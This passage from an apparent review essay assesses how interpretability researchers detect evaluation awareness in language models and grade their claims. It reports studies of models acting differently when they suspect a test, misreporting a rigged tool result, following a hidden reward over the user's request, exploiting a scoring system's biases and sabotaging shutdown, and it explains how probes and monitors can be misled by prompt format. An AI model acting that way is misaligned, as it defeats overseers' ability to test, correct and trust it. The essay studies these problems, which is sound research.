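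The sign appeared nearly three times as often on real conversations as on HarmBench, a safety test, and this is harder to explain. On 14.0% of HarmBench prompts, the original Qwen's output mentioned that somebody might be evaluating it. Across 3,176 prompts from 16 datasets, the sign tended to appear where the original model's output mentioned that something looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less likely to appear where the output suggested that the request was meant to evaluate the model (−0.09). Suspicion of being evaluated matters more for safety, because it gives a model a reason to behave well.

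The sign also misses cases. On AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, the sign appeared only 6.3% of the time even when the prompt included an explicit statement that this was an evaluation. In another set of agent tasks, it appeared 0.4% of the time. The same statement had a very large effect on HarmBench, so it seems more likely that the model took in the statement but left out the sign than that it disbelieved the statement. Donnelly and colleagues point out that these tasks look very different from the model's training examples, which would explain why it left out the sign. A missing sign is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to recognise a test.

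So the sign is reliable, but it mostly indicates whether a prompt looks like an exam question. A detector that correctly tracked suspicion about the motive for a request would score badly against it. The extra training may also have changed Qwen's activations enough to make detectors built on the original model fail. Training a new probe on the altered model's activations would show whether the information was still there. The study gives good reason not to trust these detectors without further validation, but it does not show that they fail to detect suspicion of a safety test.

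### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no labels of what the model believes. They train two copies of a language model together. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation and describes it in words. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the reconstructions is

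1 − (mean of |h − ĥ|<sup>2</sup>) / (mean of |h − h̄|<sup>2</sup>).

This score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. The versions for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the copies don't seem to be using a hidden code. But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, one for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims are right more often when they describe general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

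Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings in other ways. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. They made three checks:

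- They replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.
- They counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual answer came up early, while other foreign languages were hardly ever mentioned.
- They looked for a cause in the training data, and found examples where the prompt was an English translation but the answer was still in the original language.

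The count of languages uses the same verbaliser as the original finding, so it is not independent evidence, but it does rule out that the verbaliser mentions foreign languages at random. Changing "vodka" doesn't rely on the verbaliser, but it rules out only one cue. The training data is much better evidence, since a fault in the verbaliser could not have put those examples there. Still, the data supports the explanation of why the model switched languages more than it supports the claim about what the model represented. Such examples could teach a model to respond to traces of Russian in English prose without representing anything about the user.

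In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491, along with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

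They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside the model contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The graph relies on sparse autoencoders rather than a language model's description, so it is unlikely to reproduce a false explanation from the verbaliser. But it supports only the account of where the number came from. It doesn't show whether the model intended to mislead the user, which is the label Smith and colleagues say is missing.

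A third case tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The model's choice of numbers is a check independent of the verbaliser, even though the reconstructor is not. The result is good evidence that what the descriptions captured played a causal role in this set-up, though the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

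### Checking for unspoken awareness

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it was being tested. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

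The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare, which matters because the counting rule is lenient. Anthropic used the same rule with its activation oracle. However, if descriptions were independent, the rate would reach 16% with only about one description in 290 suggesting awareness. The rule therefore counts isolated remarks, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider less reliable than recurring ones.

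They accept that they cannot compare the results with the model's true beliefs. Instead, they checked whether the measure moves when those beliefs should change. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The measure moved in the expected direction each time, though several differences from rewriting were within the margin of error. All three checks use the same verbaliser and grader, so their value depends on which rival explanations they rule out.

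The comparison with real use included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, so harmful content alone is unlikely to explain the high rates on safety tests. The steering direction came from a prompt that announced a test. If the researchers took the descriptions while steering was active, part of the effect may just show that the verbaliser can read a direction they had inserted. Rewriting changed the format as well as the realism, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab.

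The descriptions may therefore reflect a text's resemblance to a benchmark rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. For instance, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. Real conversations in which students paste in old exam questions would be a good control, because they have the format of a test without being one.

The verbaliser might also add its own inferences. It is a modified copy of Opus 4.6, so if an activation encodes a contrived blackmail plot, the verbaliser may infer that the plot is a test even if the original model had not. Asking a model afterwards has much the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser is less able to make such inferences because it receives a single activation, not the whole transcript.

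The blackmail test comes closer to providing ground truth, because Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The verbaliser's descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response could explain part of this, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model is aware. But their conclusion that the method can detect unspoken awareness seems too strong, because format could still explain the results.

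A separate experiment tested whether an AI auditor could discover a known behaviour. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, auditors that could use the verbaliser succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on documents about these biases, so it may have been drawing on those documents rather than on the activations. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to show which it was using.

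### Rating the evidence

Similar doubts apply to much research on human-like motives in AI. Schlatter and colleagues found models sabotaging attempts to shut them down and treated this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. How answers are scored can matter as much as how they are interpreted. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers from models that had supposedly become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and whether scores exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned.

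Gupta and colleagues want researchers to say whether their evidence is behavioural (what a model does), functional (what effects its behaviour has) or causal-mechanistic (why the behaviour happens). In their view, claims about a model's intentions need causal-mechanistic evidence. Despite the name, such evidence doesn't have to describe the model's parts and how they are organised, since the cause may be a training signal or something in the prompt. One of their examples is an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who removed a single direction from the activations of several models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their general abilities hardly changed. This shows that the direction has a causal role in refusal, which is much less than is needed to meet the mechanism requirement.

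Critics may object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, as it was with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation. People can act on uncertain evidence without calling it settled.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to rate such evidence systematically in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them judged whether each of 19 studies measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use, settling disagreements by majority vote. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because models might have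 memorised the answers to questions about themselves.

The rating for situational awareness depends heavily on the raters' standards. Stricter scoring of the same studies would lower it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". The rating also covers only models released by mid-2025. It fits poorly with AISI's later finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could pick out the test in 80% of pairs, although telling tests from real use is only one part of situational awareness.

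Uuk and colleagues found the evidence from behavioural tests of deception more robust than the evidence from questions about models' self-knowledge, and they recommend that regulators prioritise the behavioural tests. But the most sophisticated examples of deception that Smith and colleagues knew of relied on the models' written reasoning, so success in detecting them may not carry over to deception that a model keeps out of its written reasoning. None of the 19 studies earned a high rating for generalising to real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may be unable to earn such a rating for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

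## Matching claims to evidence

Uuk and colleagues rated other people's studies after publication, but several groups have proposed rules that interpretability researchers could apply to their own claims before publishing. Some of these rules require a particular kind of evidence, some require the general virtues of a scientific explanation, and some require success at a practical task.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

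Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. An association claim is that two things vary together. An intervention claim is that changing one thing changes another on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not establish a stronger one.

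The running example is refusal. If a probe on one layer's activations predicts whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there affects refusal on the prompts they tested. They can't yet say that they have found the mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new tricks for getting round refusals. A counterfactual claim would be that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying.

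Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable at present, partly because they depend on what else stays fixed. That seems too pessimistic about single runs, because researchers can repeat a run with the same prompt and the same random choices, change one activation and see what the model does. Knowing what the change meant is harder. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of identification, and compare it to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will not distinguish them, but a magnet will.

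To find out how often papers claim more than their evidence supports, they collected 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They compared the kind of evidence each paper's method can provide with the kind of claim its wording suggests. For example, probing provides evidence of association, but they counted the word "encodes" as making a counterfactual claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of ratings, with some human oversight.

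Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than their evidence. The gap was one step in 76 of these, typically a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit", and two steps in the other 23. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rate every claim using the same fixed instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the kind of evidence but only 0.56 on the strength of the wording. All seven models gave the same wording rating to just 34.4% of claims. The share of claims judged stronger than their evidence ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. For Opus 4.5, that share was 41.9%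 with the fixed instructions, down from 53.5% in its original ratings.

The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on the rater. Higher agreement would not have shown that the figure was right either, because the models learned from much the same literature, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the disagreement probably comes from words like "encodes". The raters were told to treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A researcher could follow the checklist and still write a sentence that the raters would judge two steps too strong. The raters also ignored hedges, so they counted "may encode" as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%. They say they measured what a hasty reader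 might conclude, not what the researchers meant or whether the findings were right.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would have researchers say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions that make their evidence support it, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For example, someone who patches a direction and concludes that the model uses it is assuming that the patch doesn't activate a normally idle pathway. In two audits, of 10 and 30 papers, Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions.

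*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes automating some of this checking. Its checklist is for claims that a small circuit carries out a task, and a language model checks whether the written explanation reports evidence for each item. This could catch missing experiments, but it wouldn't show whether the reported ones were done well.

### Scientific virtues

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that people should evaluate AI models by how they work as well as by what they do, and that this requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism each time they look, including on inputs unlike the ones they started with. It is predictive if researchers can use it to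 predict how the model will behave in conditions they haven't tried.

Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose also that one neuron drives this choice, and that in the data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit every sentence in the data. To decide between them, researchers would need sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

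Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three criteria and judge that none meets all three. They think attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, meet none of the criteria. Sparse autoencoders may be falsifiable and predictive but are not reproducible. Concept bottleneck models, which must make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable and may be reproducible but are not predictive. Probes are reproducible, and may be falsifiable and predictive.

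Lee and colleagues rate probes as reproducible without arguing for it, and the rating is doubtful. Training the same kind of probe twice on the same activations usually gives much the same result. But their definition also requires results to hold on unfamiliar inputs, and many truth probes failed when researchers negated or reworded the statements. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the scores of evaluation-awareness probes also depend on the prompt that researchers use to construct the probe's direction, and different prompts produce different rankings of models. "Maybe" would be a fairer rating. Rating whole families of methods is also odd, since a probe that is good evidence for a modest claim can be poor evidence for a more ambitious one.

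Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are more concerned with choosing between explanations. They cite two groups who proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same algorithmic task, although both mechanisms seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would first exclude explanations that fail their four conditions for being mechanistic, then compare the rest mainly on three virtues. These include simplicity and fruitfulness (success with observations made after the explanation was proposed).

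The third is being hard to vary, so that no small change to an explanation would improve it. Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log P(x | E) − k(E),

where P(x | E) is the probability it gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that sparse autoencoders do badly here, because researchers can always add more directions when the existing ones don't fit.

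They are more optimistic about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would give its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the computation would be very long. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a guarantee still close to the true accuracy. This is an unusually strict test, since a wrong explanation can't produce a good guarantee by luck. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, and it is unclear what one would prove about whether a model recognizes tests.

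In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose scoring all methods on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Researchers now use incompatible scales, which makes it hard to compare a circuit made of neurons with one made of attention heads. Human interpretability is worth having, but a description can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

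### Judging a method by its usefulness

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It recommends choosing an objective task that stands in for a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only if those fail. The team's study of shutdown resistance, for instance, needed only Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and a clearer prompt. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

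The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, mostly making them reconstruct activations more accurately. It now thinks this work taught it little, because nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error was useful for. It learned more by testing whether the autoencoders helped with particular tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one such test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Some probes received only the autoencoder directions, usually 16 or 128, along which activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including the ordinary linear probe.

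The researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the baseline methods would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. With autoencoder probes among the options, this procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with an ordinary linear probe, they did no better with mislabelled examples and often did worse on altered inputs.

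The choice of baseline made a large difference. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Autoencoder probes that could use the whole prompt beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use the whole prompt too. This comparison used at most 60 datasets, so the fall amounts to about half a dozen of them. Still, the 19.6% figure alone would have made autoencoders look better than they were.

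Testing on a task can also expose a bad label. One autoencoder direction, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 at identifying which sentences in a dataset contained the phrase "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The direction was not active on the French phrase, so it detected English mentions of living rooms rather than mentions in any language.

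But success on a task doesn't show what a direction represents. Another direction distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, and it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. This direction was fairly useful by the pragmatic standard, but given what it responded to, it would presumably stop working if people tidied up the ends of their texts.

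Meeting the pragmatic standard therefore shows that a method helps with the task on the data tested, and that simpler methods do not help as much. It does not show what the method detects or whether it will keep working. The DeepMind team recognizes this and warns researchers to ask constantly how their chosen task might differ from the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. In practice, under both positions, researchers should test a method where the competing explanations predict different results.

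Usefulness is harder to separate from the question of what is represented when the task is itself a measurement. The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. When Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The team concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and that interpretability researchers fixed them with simple steering, which sparse autoencoders could not outperform.

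Whether 8% is a better estimate than 0% depends on what the steering did. If it stopped the model from recognising tests, 8% is evidence of how the model would behave in real use. If it made the model less careful in general, the figure is an artefact. Nobody knows the true rate in real use, so neither estimate can be checked against it. The result still gave Anthropic a reason not to trust the 0%, but using the 8% as a measurement requires knowing what the steering direction represents.

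### One claim at four strengths

No organisation has adopted a standard that grades claims by strength, with evidence requirements for each grade. The table combines the proposals above with the experiments on probes and interventions, and other people could reasonably set its boundaries differently.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Whether agreement is enough | Mechanism needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test status is decodable | A probe that predicts it on new prompts and beats simple cues | Yes, if probes built from different kinds of prompt agree | None |
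| The model uses it | Specific interventions, within the normal range of activations, that change behaviour | Not agreement among probes, but agreement among different interventions can be | A causal role, and some knowledge of what reads the direction |
| The model represents that it is being tested | Evidence of use, plus cases that separate tests from exam format, high stakes and fiction | Only if the methods between them rule out the main rivals | Enough of the instrument mechanism to know what else could cause the reading |
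| This reading will hold for the next model | Predictions that researchers make in advance and check on several models | No, because past models may share a condition that the next one lacks | Knowledge of what the reading depends on, and a check that this still holds |

The first claim, that test status is decodable, is modest because the layout of a multiple-choice question can be enough to make it so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. It compared the best ones with random directions and with classifiers given only the length of a prompt or its special tokens. These are good controls, but they don't rule out the possibility that the probes detect layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts so that format and purpose no longer went together, and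 concluded that probes may be responding to format. It tested only linear probes on one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Matching the training prompts helps, but isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained its probe on 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differed only in wording that suggested a test or real use. However, it evaluated the probe on one set of real conversations and three benchmarks, where format again correlates with purpose. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* found that a direction constructed to carry no information about evaluation still recovered much of each published score. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond decodability, though these results don't show that models fail to represent tests.

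Probes can't establish that a model uses information, however many of them agree, because they all measure what information is present. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predicted when a model would give in and change its answer. In one model, the direction's predictive score was 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it had no effect on behaviour. In a second model, the direction scored 0.710, and removing it also had no effect. In a third, the direction scored 0.778, and removing it reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

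The paper suggests that better probes find directions that matter more. That is plausible, but even if probe quality made no difference, the best of the three probes would have a one-in-three chance of being the one whose direction had an effect. The paper does not infer a threshold from three models.

To show that a model represents being tested, researchers also have to connect the state they changed to that property rather than a related one. Behaviour alone leaves a lot of freedom here, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the output by about Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. If the later layers ignore some other change u, then Ju = 0, so

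J(v + u) = Jv.

Steering with v + u therefore has the same effect as steering with v, and there are infinitely many such vectors. They all share the part that later layers respond to, so the ambiguity matters less for steering than for detection. If someone uses a steering vector as a detector, u can change the readings without changing the behaviour.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a more demanding check. It compares a vector for one ethical framework with a matched vector for a rival framework on the same score, and finds them interchangeable. Researchers could do the same for evaluation awareness by building one vector from tests and another from high-stakes work for real users. If both made the model mention evaluations equally often, neither would be good evidence of a representation of being tested. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible,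 Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a similar warning about attention heads. Even if a behaviour fails without a head and a probe can decode a property from that head, researchers still need matched interventions before claiming that the head represents the property.

Agreement between well-chosen methods can be enough at this level. Suppose a probe does not fire when real users paste in exam questions, an intervention changes how the model treats tests but not how it treats other high-stakes work, and the model's own answers are consistent with both results. Format and high stakes would then be poor explanations of the whole pattern. Researchers would need to understand their methods well enough to choose those cases, but they would not need to know how the model recognises a test.

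A claim about the next model is the hardest to support. Researchers usually can't use one model's probe on another, because the numbers in the two models' activations don't correspond. They reuse the procedure for building the probe, which has to give comparable readings in different models. Suppose a probe built from one prompt scores an old model at 0.6 and a new one at 0.8, while a probe built from another prompt scores the old model at 0.7 and the new one at 0.5. More test questions would make all four scores more precise without settling which model scores higher. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* recommends averaging over prompts, which here gives both models 0.65.

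A procedure that has worked on ten models may still fail on the eleventh if the new model's developer has changed something the readings depend on, such as how the model uses written reasoning. Researchers who know what the readings depend on can check that part, as toxicologists compare only the stages at which two species are likely to differ. They could also record in advance the score they expect a detector to give on, say, exam questions from real users of the new model. If the prediction is wrong, they should validate the detector again before comparing the new model's score with the old one's.
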